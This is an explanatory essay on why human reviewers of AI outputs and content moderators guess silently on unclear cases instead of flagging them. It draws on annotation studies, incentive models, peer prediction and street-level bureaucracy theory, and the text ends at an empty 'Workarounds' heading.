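# Why human reviewers of AI outputs guess instead of flagging unclear cases

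## What reviewers can do with an unclear case

Human reviewers of AI outputs are paid to judge what an AI system has produced against written guidelines. Content moderators do much the same job on online posts, so "reviewer" here includes them. Every reviewer eventually meets an unclear case, which is an item they cannot settle because it is ambiguous, because the guidelines do not cover it or contradict each other, or because they do not know enough about the subject. They can raise a flag, which is any signal, attached to the item or sent separately, that the case is unclear, or they can make a silent guess, which is an ordinary answer that does not show the case was unclear. A guideline writer who receives only silent guesses has no reason to think that anything needs fixing.

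### The reviewers and their work

Raters score chatbot answers or choose the better of two. Alba (2023), in *Google’s Bard A.I. chatbot is being trained by contractors*, described raters of Google's chatbot Bard. They judged whether an answer was helpful, based on qualities such as specificity, freshness and coherence, and whether it contained anything harmful or misleading. Some tasks had a three-minute deadline.

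Red-teamers attack a chatbot by writing prompts meant to draw out an unsafe reply. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2023), in *All that Agrees Is Not Gold*, studied 350 such conversations, each of which 104 raters had judged on 16 safety questions. Benchmark checkers look for faulty items in the tests developers use to compare models. For *Do Composed Image Retrieval Benchmarks Require Multimodal Composition?* (2026), nine people marked queries from image-search tests as valid or invalid. Moderators decide whether a post stays up. Software sorts the posts first and passes the unclear or sensitive ones to people, as Stenzel, Mosene and Efferenn explain in *Inside content moderation*, so a moderator's queue contains many hard cases by design.

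Developers use these judgments to train and evaluate models, and platforms act on them directly. Benchmarks usually treat human ratings as "ground truth", although people often disagree. In *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) found surprisingly little research on what happens when developers ignore this disagreement. A single rating probably matters little. Google told Alba that ratings do not directly affect its models' output and are only one of the ways it promotes accuracy. A gap in the guidelines is more serious, because hundreds of reviewers may fill it in the same way and repeat the same mistake across the whole dataset.

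### One item, from client to reviewer and back

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she has missed two days of lisinopril, a drug for high blood pressure, and asks how much to take tonight. The chatbot names a dose. (The Bard raters' instructions did include an example about lisinopril doses, according to Alba.) Suppose also that one guideline calls a specific and direct answer "helpful", another calls personal advice about medication doses "unsafe", and the form accepts only one verdict.

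The client, the company that wants the judgments, issues the guidelines and supplies the items. It often hires a vendor, an outsourcing firm that employs or contracts the reviewers. *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023) draws on 160 hours of observation in two Indian annotation centres. The vendor's headquarters won the contracts and passed them to the centres, where managers dealt with the client, team leads ran the daily work, and reviewers made the judgments. A question about the lisinopril item would have to pass from reviewer to team lead to manager before it reached anyone who could rewrite the rule.

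The time a reviewer spends on an unclear case still counts toward average handling time, the mean time per item, which managers compare with a baseline agreed between the vendor and the client. Some projects use an hourly target instead. In both cases, a team works through a sample and proposes a figure for the client to approve. One team lead recalled a project where his team found 50 items an hour realistic, but the client insisted on 60 to 70.

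The verdict may then go to a quality check, where a senior reviewer can change it. In the Indian centres, every changed verdict counted as an error against the first reviewer. Some projects add more layers. *StarFlow* (2025), on turning sketches into software workflows, describes a vendor team of 24 in India whose annotations each went through at least three stages of review. Extra layers catch slips, but they probably help less when two rules contradict each other, since every checker works from the same guidelines.

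Clients and vendors also score reviewers with gold items, which have a known answer and are mixed unmarked into the ordinary work. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (Tseng, Stent and Maida, 2020), a guide based on a workshop with more than 30 project managers at the financial-data company Bloomberg, recommends that at least 5 percent of items be gold. The known answers can depend on information that reviewers never see. Wang and colleagues found that the raters' majority verdict differed from the safety experts' gold label on 34 percent of conversations. In 30 percent, the majority chose "safe" and the experts "unsafe"; in 4 percent, it was the other way round. The two groups agreed least on company-specific policies, which may rest on internal context that raters lack. For example, the experts marked a user's cheerful chat about Fourth of July fireworks unsafe because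 fireworks are regulated goods.

The client gets mostly numbers back. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues describe daily reports that listed items received, completed and pending, along with headcount and hours. A three-hour software failure was noted in one line under the table. Managers did take requests for clarification to clients. But if a rater had given the lisinopril item a verdict on time, it would have appeared in the report as one more completed task.

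### Why the source of the trouble matters

The lisinopril item could be unclear for three reasons. The conversation may lack the information anyone would need to judge whether the advice was safe, because the user never gave her usual dose or mentioned her kidneys. Somebody then has to supply the context or drop the item. Two rules in the instructions may conflict, which the client could fix by adding one sentence on which rule takes priority. Or the rater may not know what a normal dose is, in which case the item should go to someone who does.

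Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) make a similar division in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, after reviewing 132 publications and interviewing ten researchers with annotation experience. When the data contain too little information, they call the problem "impossibility" and recommend reprocessing or filtering the data. When the instructions contain too little, they call it "ambiguity" and recommend improving the instructions or the labels. Their other three categories are error, subjectivity and the identity of the annotator, with no separate category for missing knowledge.

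The categories listed above can overlap. *In Search of Ambiguity* (2021) attributes ambiguity to the combination of an item and the guidelines, and offers a useful test for telling it from difficulty. A difficult item needs an expert, whereas an ambiguous one would leave even the expert unsure what to do. A pharmacist, for example, would know whether the dose was right but would be no surer than the rater which box to tick.

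The causes of disagreement are hard to sort out afterwards. *Different Tastes of Entities* (2024), on the labelling of names in text, attributes 67.2 percent of the disagreements in its Bavarian sample to annotator error, a category that includes gaps in knowledge. Yet many of those "errors" would have been acceptable under some version of the English guidelines. When two assessors classified the same 50 disputed English items, they had most trouble deciding whether the context was missing from the text or from the annotator's knowledge. The reviewer who labelled the item could often have told them, but a label alone doesn't record the reason.

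Gaps in the instructions are the most useful to find, because one fix covers every later item of the same kind. *From Disagreement to Understanding* (2025) treats them as design flaws that clearer instructions can often fix. Teams try to catch them early. For *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators worked through about 50 pilot items, and the team answered questions and revised the guidelines before the main work began. A pilot of that size can miss rare cases. If the two dosage rules conflict on one item in 200, a random sample of 50 has a 78 percent chance of containing no example. Some projects in the Indian centres produced more than 50,000 annotations a day, and at that volume the same conflict would come up about 250 times daily, when only the reviewers can report it.

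### Five responses

| Response | In the lisinopril case | What the guideline writer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Silent guess | The rater ticks "helpful" and moves on | Nothing |
| Skip | The rater declines the item | Someone declined it, for reasons unknown |
| Answer with a note | The rater ticks "helpful" and writes that two rules conflict | The conflict, and how this rater resolved it, if anyone reads the note |
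| Asking a colleague | A neighbour replies that the team marks these "helpful" | Nothing, though the team now has an unwritten rule |
| Escalation | The rater sends the question to someone with authority to decide the case or change the rule | The conflict, with a chance to settle it for everyone |

Skipping an unclear case keeps a doubtful label out of the data. Contractors who rated Google's Gemini could once skip prompts far outside their expertise, according to Engadget's *Google accused of using novices to fact-check Gemini's AI answers*. But a skip doesn't show whether the reviewer lacked medical knowledge, for example, or found the rules contradictory. Harvey and colleagues suggest an option for marking an item as impossible to annotate, which would help to separate faulty items from faulty instructions. An "Unsure" button lets reviewers flag a case but doesn't record the reason. The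 raters in the study by Wang and colleagues had one for every safety question and used it 6.2 percent of the time.

A reviewer's note on an unclear case helps only if someone reads it. The Bard raters' only direct way to reach Google was a comments field on each task, and they told Alba that they did not know where their feedback went.

Reviewers can get a better answer by asking a neighbour. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues saw annotators tilt their monitors towards each other to ask whether a blurry bottle was Coke or Dr Pepper. The tracking system credited each decision to one person, so it did not record the consultation. Asking a neighbour can also spread mistakes. Tseng and colleagues caution that equally inexperienced annotators may reinforce one another's misreadings when they should be asking a manager.

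The same guide has a sensible procedure for escalation. The reviewer sends the question up, sets the item aside and works on others until a written reply arrives, for example within 24 hours. All reviewers see the answer. But Tseng and colleagues make a large exception. They advise against encouraging questions when several reviewers judge the same item or when the task calls for subjective judgment, because the extra guidance would skew the results. This is statistically sound, since agreement means little unless people judge independently. During training periods, they suggest a debrief after a batch of items instead. Still, a project that measures quality by agreement has a reason to discourage questions, even though they are the only response that reliably exposes a gap in the instructions.

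### Three identical guesses

An agreement score measures how often reviewers give the same item the same label. The simplest version is the share of matching pairs. *Counting on Consensus* (2026) makes the case for scores that correct for chance, because raw agreement can overstate reliability. The best known for two reviewers is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

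If two reviewers each label 90 percent of items "safe", they would agree on 82 percent by chance (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they actually agree on 90 percent, their kappa is only 0.44. The nine benchmark checkers averaged a kappa of about 0.46 across pairs, and they disagreed mostly on borderline queries.

Raters can agree on a label even when the guidelines do not settle the case. Three raters might all notice the conflict in the lisinopril item and still tick "helpful". One follows whichever rule comes first in the document, another remembers what a neighbour did last week, and the third trusts the chatbot's confident tone. The client then files a unanimous label. Researchers often take such high agreement as a sign of good guidelines. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025), for example, states, "High agreement indicates clear instructions and straightforward data".

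Correcting for chance does not help, because these guesses matched for reasons other than chance. Those reasons need not be strong. If each of three raters, judging alone, has an 80 percent chance of choosing "helpful" when in doubt, all three will match 52 percent of the time.

Managers who then look for problems will usually start with the items on which reviewers disagreed. Tseng and colleagues recommend checking some unanimous ones too, and in this example only that check could find the gap. If the reviewers had disagreed, the conflict would have been visible, but managers might have misread it. Harvey and colleagues cite research in which managers treated low agreement as annotator error and rejected the work.

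Even careful teams rely too heavily on agreement between annotators. *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* reports that the five annotators each chose a different label on only about 1 percent of items, and takes this as evidence against systematic ambiguity in the guidelines. The evidence is weak, because five people choosing at random from five labels would all differ on just under 4 percent of items, and people who lean towards the same labels would do so less often. Replacing the people with models doesn't solve the problem. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three families of language models diagnosed pupils' difficulties in maths tutoring, agreed with one another more than with the human consensus, and erred in the same direction.

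Guessing can still be reasonable. The rater may have good instincts about which rule matters more, the stakes of one label are low, and a stalled queue delays everyone. Sometimes the client has asked for roughly this, as in the Bard guidelines' instruction to check for misleading content "based on your current knowledge or quick web search". It is harder to explain why raters leave no record that they guessed, since they can guess and flag the same case. Where a comments field exists, a rater can tick "helpful", type "dosage rule conflicts with specificity rule" and move on within seconds. Pay and penalties partly explain why raters don't do this, but a reviewer may also doubt that anyone will read the note, or may not think of the problem as theirs to report.

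## When guessing pays better than flagging

A reviewer who is paid per item and cares only about money will guess whenever guessing pays better than flagging. Nobody is quite like that, but when guessing does pay better, pay alone can explain why reviewers don't tell the client about unclear cases, without assuming that they are lazy or afraid.

### The price of one unclear case

She earns b for each finished item. On an unclear case, she has a chance p of picking the label an auditor would accept. The client audits a share a of the items, and a caught error costs her L, which could be a deduction, a lost bonus or a lower score that brings her less work later. On average:

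value of a guess = b − a(1 − p)L

A flag spares her the penalty. But she may receive only a share s of the fee for a flagged item, and the flag takes extra time t, which she could have spent earning w an hour on other items:

value of a flag = sb − wt

Flagging pays when the penalty the reviewer avoids, a(1 − p)L, is larger than the fee she gives up, (1 − s)b, plus the cost of her time, wt.

In a hypothetical example, a reviewer earns $0.50 per item and completes 30 items an hour, so her time is worth $15 an hour. The client audits one item in ten, and each error it catches costs her $2. If she has a 60 percent chance of guessing right, a guess carries an expected penalty of 0.1 × 0.4 × $2, or $0.08. A four-minute flag, such as an email to the team lead with a screenshot, costs $1.00 of her time. Even if she gets the full fee for the flagged item, she ends up 92 cents worse off than if she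 had guessed. The penalty would have to exceed $25, the fee for 50 items, before flagging left her better off. Her doubts barely matter here, because even if she were certain to be wrong, the expected penalty would be only 20 cents.

A flag that takes 15 seconds costs about $0.06. Flagging then pays better than guessing, but by less than two cents, so small changes reverse the result again.

| Case | Guess earns | Flag earns | Better choice |
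|---|---|---|---|
| Four-minute flag, full credit | $0.42 | −$0.50 | Guess |
| 15-second flag, full credit | $0.42 | $0.44 | Flag |
| 15-second flag, half credit | $0.42 | $0.19 | Guess |
| 15-second flag, full credit, reviewer 80 percent sure | $0.46 | $0.44 | Guess |
| 15-second flag, full credit, audits reach 1 unclear case in 100 | $0.49 | $0.44 | Guess |

No reviewer does this sum for each item. Over hundreds of items, though, people probably learn which habits cost them money.

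The value of reviewers' time varies widely. *JudgmentBench* (2026), a comparison of two ways of judging legal work, reports typical rates of $100 to $150 an hour for its recruited annotators. At $100 an hour, an 8-cent penalty would justify spending less than three seconds on a flag, although these annotators presumably also have more to lose from an error. For a reviewer on an hourly wage, flagging doesn't directly reduce her pay, and w stands for the damage to her average handling time. A client could prevent most of that damage by leaving flagged items out of the average.

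The time it takes to flag a question is also the easiest part of the trade-off for a designer to change. In *UrduMMLU* (2026), a test of language models' command of Urdu, annotators checked multiple-choice questions and could flag them by selecting one of five preset categories, which takes seconds and still gives a reason. They could do this with or without choosing an answer, and the organisers demonstrated each category on real items in a live session beforehand.

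### Audits that miss the unclear cases

An audit rate of one in ten overstates how often unclear cases are checked, because clients choose clear cases as the gold items used for audits. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) recommends this because when thoughtful people split evenly on an item, a "wrong" answer doesn't show whether the annotator was careless. The paper's method ranks items by the certainty of a reward model, a model trained to predict which of two answers people prefer, and keeps the most certain ones. In most of the six datasets examined, the reward model matched the human label on more than 90 percent of the most certain tenth of items.

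In a test on 90 annotators recruited through the survey platform Prolific, the gold items separated accurate from inaccurate annotators better than items containing an explicit instruction such as "Please select the first option". The gold items are therefore a good test of attention, but they leave out nearly all the items a reviewer might need to flag. If audits reach one unclear case in 100, the expected penalty for guessing falls to 0.8 cents, and a flag has to take less than two seconds to pay as well as a guess.

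How reviewers are paid can weaken the penalty further. Liu and colleagues model an annotator who receives a base wage, plus a bonus if she scores high enough on the gold items. As the number of gold items grows, a conscientious annotator becomes almost certain to pass, so she can reduce her effort until she is close to the passing score. By the same logic, a reviewer who is well above the passing score loses almost nothing from one more error, even if the bonus is large.

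A senior reviewer's quality check does cover unclear cases, but p is then the chance that the checker reads the guidelines as the reviewer did, and reviewers can learn a checker's habits. A reviewer who predicts the checker correctly nine times in ten has an expected penalty of 2 cents, so guessing pays better than even a 15-second flag. When she guesses, the client still doesn't know that two of its rules conflict.

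Economic models of annotation mostly treat guessing as a lack of effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models an annotator who compares two chatbot answers either carefully or, in effect, by tossing a coin. The company wants to pay for care but can't observe it, so the paper proposes checking whether each annotator's choices are consistent with one another. This suits matters of taste, which have no true label. But the annotator must choose one of the two answers, so the model leaves out a careful person who finds the question unanswerable. A rater who always resolved the lisinopril conflict in favour of "helpful" would look perfectly consistent.

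### One person pays, everyone benefits

The only benefit of flagging considered so far is protection from a penalty. A flag can also lead to a better rule, which makes every later item of that kind easier to review. But the whole team and the client share that benefit, while only the reviewer who flags the item spends the time.

The dosage conflict comes up about 250 times a day. If a clarified rule raised the chance of a correct label from 60 to 90 percent, with the same audit rate and penalty, the reviewers would together save 250 × 0.1 × 0.3 × $2, or $15 a day. If there are 100 reviewers, the one who wrote the four-minute email gets 15 cents a day. She needs about six days to recover her 92 cents, while the team as a whole saves that much on the first morning. This assumes that the client changes the rule after one message. If it acts on one message in ten, she should expect to wait two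 months to break even, and the project may be over by then.

Each reviewer would rather someone else write the email flagging an unclear case. Economists call this a public-goods problem, and it gets worse as the team grows because each person's share of the benefit shrinks. A bounty for the first flag that leads to a rule change would address the problem directly, but it would also cause some arguments about who was first.

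### Paid to agree

When nobody can check the truth, a client can pay reviewers for matching one another. In the simplest such scheme, output agreement, a reviewer earns a reward if her report on an item matches another reviewer's. *Peer Truth Serum* (2017) gives the expected reward for reporting y after observing x as Pr(y | x), the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the other reviewer reports y. She therefore does best by reporting whatever she thinks the other reviewer is most likely to report.

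Suppose the form for the lisinopril item offered "unclear" as a third label beside "helpful" and "unsafe". If a rater thinks the item is unclear but expects 80 percent of her colleagues to tick "helpful" and 5 percent to tick "unclear", answering honestly reduces her chance of a reward from 80 percent to 5 percent. She has this incentive to guess even if the raters never collude, as long as she expects the others to guess.

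Honest reporting can also be stable under output agreement, but the condition is demanding. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) explains that when there are two possible observations, a reviewer who makes either one must believe the other reviewer most likely made the same one. Unclear cases can easily fail this test. If a rater thinks only three in ten of her colleagues will notice the conflict, flagging gives her a 30 percent chance of a match even if everyone who notices it flags it.

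In theory, reviewers can also all collect the maximum reward by giving the same answer to everything. Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, note that dishonest patterns like this often pay more than telling the truth, and design a scheme to make them less attractive. It is hard to tell how much this matters in practice, but *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction* (2016) cites a study in which such patterns did not appear to be a problem. It also mentions random checks against the truth as an alternative. These would help with careless answers but not with items that have no settled answer.

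A designer can avoid most of this by keeping the flag separate from the label, as *UrduMMLU* did. The rater can then tick "helpful", collect whatever agreement pays, and still flag the item, though flagging still takes time.

### Work that nobody counts

Even a quick flag takes time that a reviewer could spend on the next item. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, explain what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job much better than another. In their example, a factory that pays by the piece can raise volume at the expense of quality if volume is easy to count and quality isn't. They note that critics of test-based pay for teachers expected it to crowd out curiosity and creative thinking in the same way.

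A model with two tasks is enough to show the mechanism. A reviewer spends time t₁ on labels and t₂ on flags, and her effort cost depends on the total, t₁ + t₂. She earns a fixed wage plus α for each unit of measured output, and only labels are measured. Moving a minute from flags to labels raises her pay without changing her effort cost, so she will keep shifting time until she spends none on flags. A higher α strengthens this incentive. In the full model she also dislikes uncertain pay, but that doesn't change this step.

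Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that a fixed wage can be the best contract even when output can be measured well. More generally, the harder it is to measure one task, the weaker the incentives should be on any other task that competes with it for the worker's attention. This holds only if workers will put in a reasonable effort without a bonus, which is more plausible for a stable team than for anonymous contractors whom the client may never hire again.

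An employer who wants more flags can reward them, or can weaken the rewards for work that competes with flagging by lowering the hourly target. Rewarding flags brings back the original problem, since it is easy to count flags but hard to judge whether they were worth raising. Lowering the target avoids this problem.

Their other suggestion is to separate the jobs, so that one worker gets the easily measured tasks, with strong incentives, and another gets the hard-to-measure tasks, with weak ones. A vendor could let most reviewers label at speed and have a few salaried people investigate gaps in the guidelines. I think any such split would only partly work, because the person doing the labelling is the one who first meets a contradiction in the guidelines.

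### How sure is sure enough?

A client won't want a flag for every slight doubt, so it needs a threshold. The engineer C. K. Chow worked one out for pattern-recognition machines in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues give the modern form in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020). A wrong answer carries a penalty of 1, and an abstention carries a penalty of c, usually less than one half. If the most likely label has probability p, the average penalty for answering is 1 − p, so the best policy is to abstain when p is at or below 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the threshold is 80 percent.

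In the payoff model, the reviewer's threshold for flagging can differ from the client's. Her c is the cost of a flag divided by aL, the expected penalty for an answer that is certainly wrong. With the 15-second flag, c is $0.0625 / $0.20, or about 0.31, so she flags when she is less than 69 percent sure. If a wrong label costs the client $5 and handling a flag costs it $1, the client wants a flag whenever she is less than 80 percent sure. She therefore guesses when her confidence is between 69 and 80 percent, although the client would prefer a flag. With the four-minute flag, her c is 5, so she never flags.

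Benchmarks that give no credit for "I don't know" similarly reward language models for guessing. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes stating a confidence target t in the instructions, along with a matching penalty for wrong answers. If a right answer earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0, a penalty of t/(1 − t) makes answering worthwhile only when the model's confidence is above t. The penalty is 1 point for a target of 50 percent and 9 points for a target of 90 percent. Reviewer guidelines could also state a target, which would at least tell reviewers how unsure the client wants them to be before they flag a case.

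Chow's rule has two limits here. First, it depends on the reviewer's estimate of p, and a rater who applies the first dosage rule without noticing the second will feel almost certain. Second, it treats each item separately. It gives an abstention a fixed penalty, c, and no benefit to other items, whereas a flag about contradictory rules could improve 250 labels a day. With c at 0.2, a rater who is 85 percent sure which rule the client prefers should answer, even though the client would gain a lot from hearing about the conflict. The confidence required to answer without flagging should therefore be higher for gaps in guidelines than for isolated doubts.

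### Double or nothing

In *Double or Nothing*, Shah and Zhou (2014) derive a pay rule from a confidence threshold. The client chooses a threshold T and wants workers to answer when their confidence is above T and skip when it is below. Pay depends only on the gold items, where a correct answer scores 1/T, a skip scores 1 and a wrong answer scores 0. To calculate a worker's pay, the client multiplies these scores together and then by a starting amount.

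If the worker's other answers are fixed and the product so far is K, she keeps K by skipping the next gold item. If she answers, she gets K/T with probability p and nothing otherwise. Her average is then pK/T, which is more than K exactly when p is greater than T. Since any item might be gold, she should apply the same rule to every item and, when she answers, choose the label she thinks most likely.

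With T at one half, three gold items and a maximum of 80 cents, the reward starts at 10 cents. It doubles with each correct gold answer and falls to zero if any is wrong.

Wiping out the whole reward for one mistake looks excessive, but Shah and Zhou prove that no milder scheme meets their conditions. They require only that a worker gets the minimum if every gold answer she attempts is wrong, which they call "no free lunch". At confidence T she must be indifferent between answering and skipping, so:

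T × (pay if right) + (1 − T) × (pay if wrong) = pay if skipped

If the minimum payment is zero, a worker who answers one gold item wrongly and skips the rest must earn nothing. If she also answers one of the items she skipped, then by the equation her average pay across right and wrong must still be zero. Since pay can't be negative, she must earn zero whether that answer is right or wrong. Repeating this step for each skipped item shows that one wrong gold answer must reduce her pay to zero, however well she does on the others.

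Adding the scores instead of multiplying them also gives people a reason to skip items when their confidence is below T, but it pays more for random answers. In the 80-cent example with two options per item, random answers earn an average of 40 cents under addition and 10 cents under multiplication.

The harshness can hurt honest workers. A well-calibrated worker who is 95 percent sure of her answer to each of ten gold items still has about a 40 percent chance of losing the entire reward. The basic proof assumes that she cares only about average pay. A worker who needs the money this week might skip items she would probably have got right, although Shah and Zhou also extend the theory to workers who value money differently.

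Early trials of the scheme on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, produced fewer errors. But the theory assumes that every question has exactly one correct answer, which may not hold when guidelines are unclear. A rater who notices that two rules conflict may also realise that the item can't be gold (a test question with a known answer), so neither answering nor skipping affects her pay. If she skips, the client still doesn't learn why. Asking for a reason would fix that, but writing one takes time, and the scheme doesn't pay for it.

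### When flags swamp the people who read them

How easy flagging should be, and how heavily silent errors should be penalized, depends partly on how much time people have to answer flags. Luis Garicano's *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000) models a firm in which learning to solve problems and asking for help both use up resources. The helper spends time on every question, including those she can't answer. In this model, it is efficient for frontline workers to learn the common problems and pass the rare ones to specialists, who may pass the rarest ones further up.

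The specialists' workload grows quickly as reviewers flag more items. Twenty reviewers who each complete 30 items an hour get through 600. If they flag one item in 200 and each question takes a team lead four minutes, she spends 12 minutes of every hour answering them. If they flag one in 20, each hour brings her two hours of questions. In Garicano's model, it makes sense to refer more questions when communication becomes easier and fewer when training does.

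Garicano's basic model fits gaps in a rater's knowledge, such as not knowing the normal dose of lisinopril. It fits conflicts between rules less well, because nobody higher up has the answer until the client makes a decision. That decision then settles every later case, whereas in the model someone has to be found to solve each problem. Garicano also assumes that workers want what the firm wants, which the payoff model gives reason to doubt.

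*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2006) assumes a conflict of interest between banks and the government, and shows how fines can lead banks to file too many reports. Banks must tell the government about transactions that look like money laundering. A bank pays a fine if it stays silent about a transaction that investigators later prosecute, but pays nothing for reporting an innocent customer. Investigators see the report but not all of the bank's reasons for it.

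Suppose 10 percent of transactions are criminal, and the bank's monitoring gives the right signal 80 percent of the time. If the bank reports only the suspicious ones, it reports 26 percent of transactions, and 31 percent of those are criminal. Fewer than 3 percent of the rest are, so investigators know where to look. But the bank can't be sure that a transaction that looks innocent is innocent, so it weighs the cost of reporting it against the risk of a fine for not reporting it. Suppose a report costs $10, monitoring costs another $10, and investigators uncover 5 percent of the laundering that the bank fails to report. By Takáts's formulas, the bank will then monitor transactions and report only the suspicious ones if the fine is between $3,150 and $7,400. Above $7,400, it reports everything. A reported transaction is then no more likely to be criminal than any other, and prosecutions fall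 back to the level they would have without any information from the bank. Society is worse off than with no fines at all, because the bank's monitoring and paperwork achieve nothing.

The same thing can happen to flags. Suppose a client raises the penalty for an unflagged error to $30 so that reviewers will send the four-minute email. Later it adds a button that lets them flag in 15 seconds, but forgets to lower the penalty. Reviewers now do better by flagging whenever they are less than 98 percent sure, and the team lead's queue fills with items that almost anyone could have settled.

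Takáts recommends lower fines and a fee for each report, which the government could return to the banks as a group. A small fee makes a bank consider whether a report is worth reading. For reviewers, the seconds it takes to choose a category may already have the same effect.

As evidence, Takáts points to the United States, where banks and other deposit-takers increased their suspicious-activity reports by about 20,000 a year from 1997 to 2000 and by about 45,000 a year from 2001 to 2004. Money-laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. The pattern fits his model, but the attacks of September 2001 could have changed what investigators worked on. In Italy, however, Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019), in *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, compared banks before and after on-site inspections and found that inspections led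 to more reports, and that the increase was not limited to low-quality ones. This also fits Takáts's model, in which more pressure helps as long as banks report too little. Where reviewers rarely flag cases, a client is probably still far from receiving too many flags.

Flags about guidelines can also take less work to resolve than bank reports. Forty reports about different customers may each need an investigation, but a single decision can resolve forty flags that name the same two dosage rules, if someone groups them before they reach the team lead.

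## Theories of frontline discretion and workplace silence

The payoff model treats each unclear case as a fresh decision, but someone who handles hundreds of cases a day is more likely to settle on a routine for each kind and stop thinking about it. Political scientists have described this for decades in police forces, schools and welfare offices, whose staff also apply vague rules with too little time. In related work, management researchers have asked why employees who notice a problem don't mention it. Nearly all of this research is about other jobs, so its value here depends on how closely those jobs resemble reviewing.

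### How a routine becomes the policy

*Street-Level Bureaucracy* (Lipsky, 1980) examines public employees who deal directly with citizens and have wide discretion over what happens to them. Lipsky argues that legislators who can't agree on a programme's purpose often pass it anyway and leave the agency to sort out the conflict. Welfare offices, for example, are supposed to support people on low incomes and also to reduce their dependence on support. Detailed rules don't resolve the conflict. According to Lipsky, the regulations in most welfare departments were so long and changed so often that staff could be expected to follow only the basic ones. The lisinopril conflict could easily have started the same way, with one team at the client asking for useful answers, another asking for safe ones, and nobody choosing between them.

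The staff also have too little time. One observer found that a court handled 72 percent of its cases in a minute or less. Lipsky argues that extra staff bring only temporary relief, because a better free service attracts more people.

Employees who can't do the job as described do a version they can manage. They sort people into familiar types and treat each type in a standard way. These routines, Lipsky writes, "effectively become the public policies they carry out", because what citizens get depends on how employees apply the law. By the same reasoning, if 100 raters tick "helpful" whenever the dosage rules conflict, the dataset reflects a policy of preferring specific answers to cautious ones, although nobody at the client chose it.

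A routine workaround can hide the problem that led workers to adopt it. Hospitals run by the US Veterans Administration could not treat outpatients, except for veterans who needed care before an expected admission. Few of the veterans treated under this exception were ever admitted. Lipsky infers that doctors were using it for people who needed treatment but didn't need to stay. When the agency began to allow outpatient care, one hospital's new programme took 148 patients in five months, while the number under the old exception fell from 122 to 73. Fifty-one patients who had been recorded as awaiting admission moved directly to the new programme. Similarly, a client that receives a thousand "helpful" labels can't tell from them which were guesses about unclear cases.

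Routines also limit what staff find out. Lipsky describes Carl Hosticka's study of two legal-aid offices, where lawyers worked through standard forms while visitors kept trying to tell their stories in their own way. In an average interview of 35 minutes, the lawyers interrupted 10.4 times and the visitors 3.8 times. The lawyers mostly heard information the forms covered, and came to see cases as much alike. A moderator who scans every post for six familiar kinds of violation could likewise miss a seventh and believe the guidelines cover everything.

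Lipsky gives a partly psychological explanation for why staff don't report such gaps. To go on believing that they do their job well, they privately reduce the job to what they can manage and treat its limits as unavoidable. Questioning a shortcut would remind them of the job they were supposed to do. Managers also have reason not to ask, since unofficial shortcuts may be keeping the agency running. *Street Level Bureaucracy and the Corrupted World of Management* criticises Lipsky for paying too little attention to managers' own discretion. This criticism also applies to annotation centres, where a team lead who tells a reviewer "we mark these helpful" has made a rule that the client may never hear about.

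### Coping, and what it does to judgment

Researchers call these adjustments coping. Tummers, Bekkers and colleagues (2015), in *Coping During Public Service Delivery*, reviewed the literature from 1981 to 2014 and classified the ways staff cope. A summary on CORDIS, the European Union's site for research results, describes three kinds of coping: helping people, avoiding meaningful contact with them, and confronting them. Most staff in the studies helped the people they served, for example by working overtime or bending a rule in their favour.

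An update, *Revisiting coping mechanisms on the street-level* (2025), covers 165 studies and adds a family of coping behaviours in which staff involve the public in the service. It links most coping behaviours to the organisation and its surroundings, and finds that personal factors are unrelated to most of them. If that holds for reviewers, a client would get more flags by changing working conditions than by recruiting for conscientiousness.

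The three families of coping don't transfer well to AI review, because they describe how staff treat the person in front of them. A reviewer can't, for example, work late to help a woman who missed her lisinopril. Mental coping probably transfers better. *Street-level bureaucrats' cognitive coping during public service delivery* (Edri-Peer and Cohen, 2026) reviews 129 studies and lists emotional detachment, cynical reasoning and categorization among the mental strategies. A reviewer can do all three alone at a screen.

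The political theorist Bernardo Zacka spent eight months as a volunteer receptionist at an antipoverty agency in the United States, and describes how such habits form. On the first morning he was told simply to greet people, ask whether they had an appointment, and show them in. Before long a woman came in with a question his instructions didn't cover. The season for help with heating costs was also starting, and he had to turn away people who had no appointment. About three hours after he started, a man shouted at him, and Zacka replied that he was just doing his job. He took comfort in thinking that he'd had no choice, until a case manager told him that afternoon to send her anyone he thought needed to see her.

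*When the State Meets the Street* (Zacka, 2017) argues that frontline staff should be efficient, fair, responsive and respectful at once, but that under pressure they tend to settle for only some of these. Some become indifferent and just process cases, while others become enforcers or caregivers. Each disposition is a relief because it shrinks the job to something one person can do, but it also affects what staff notice. Zacka writes that ethical questions "do not come with a label", so staff have to recognize a question before they can answer it.

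An enforcer might tick "unsafe" on the lisinopril item, and a caregiver might tick "helpful" because the user sounds worried. Neither would see the case as unclear, so making it easier to flag would change nothing. If such habits build up over time, reviewers should flag less as they gain experience. A client could check this in its own records, but it would have to allow for experienced reviewers also knowing more. Zacka recommends keeping people with different outlooks in the same office because their disagreements help everyone notice what they would otherwise overlook, but paying reviewers for agreement discourages those disagreements.

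### Workarounds

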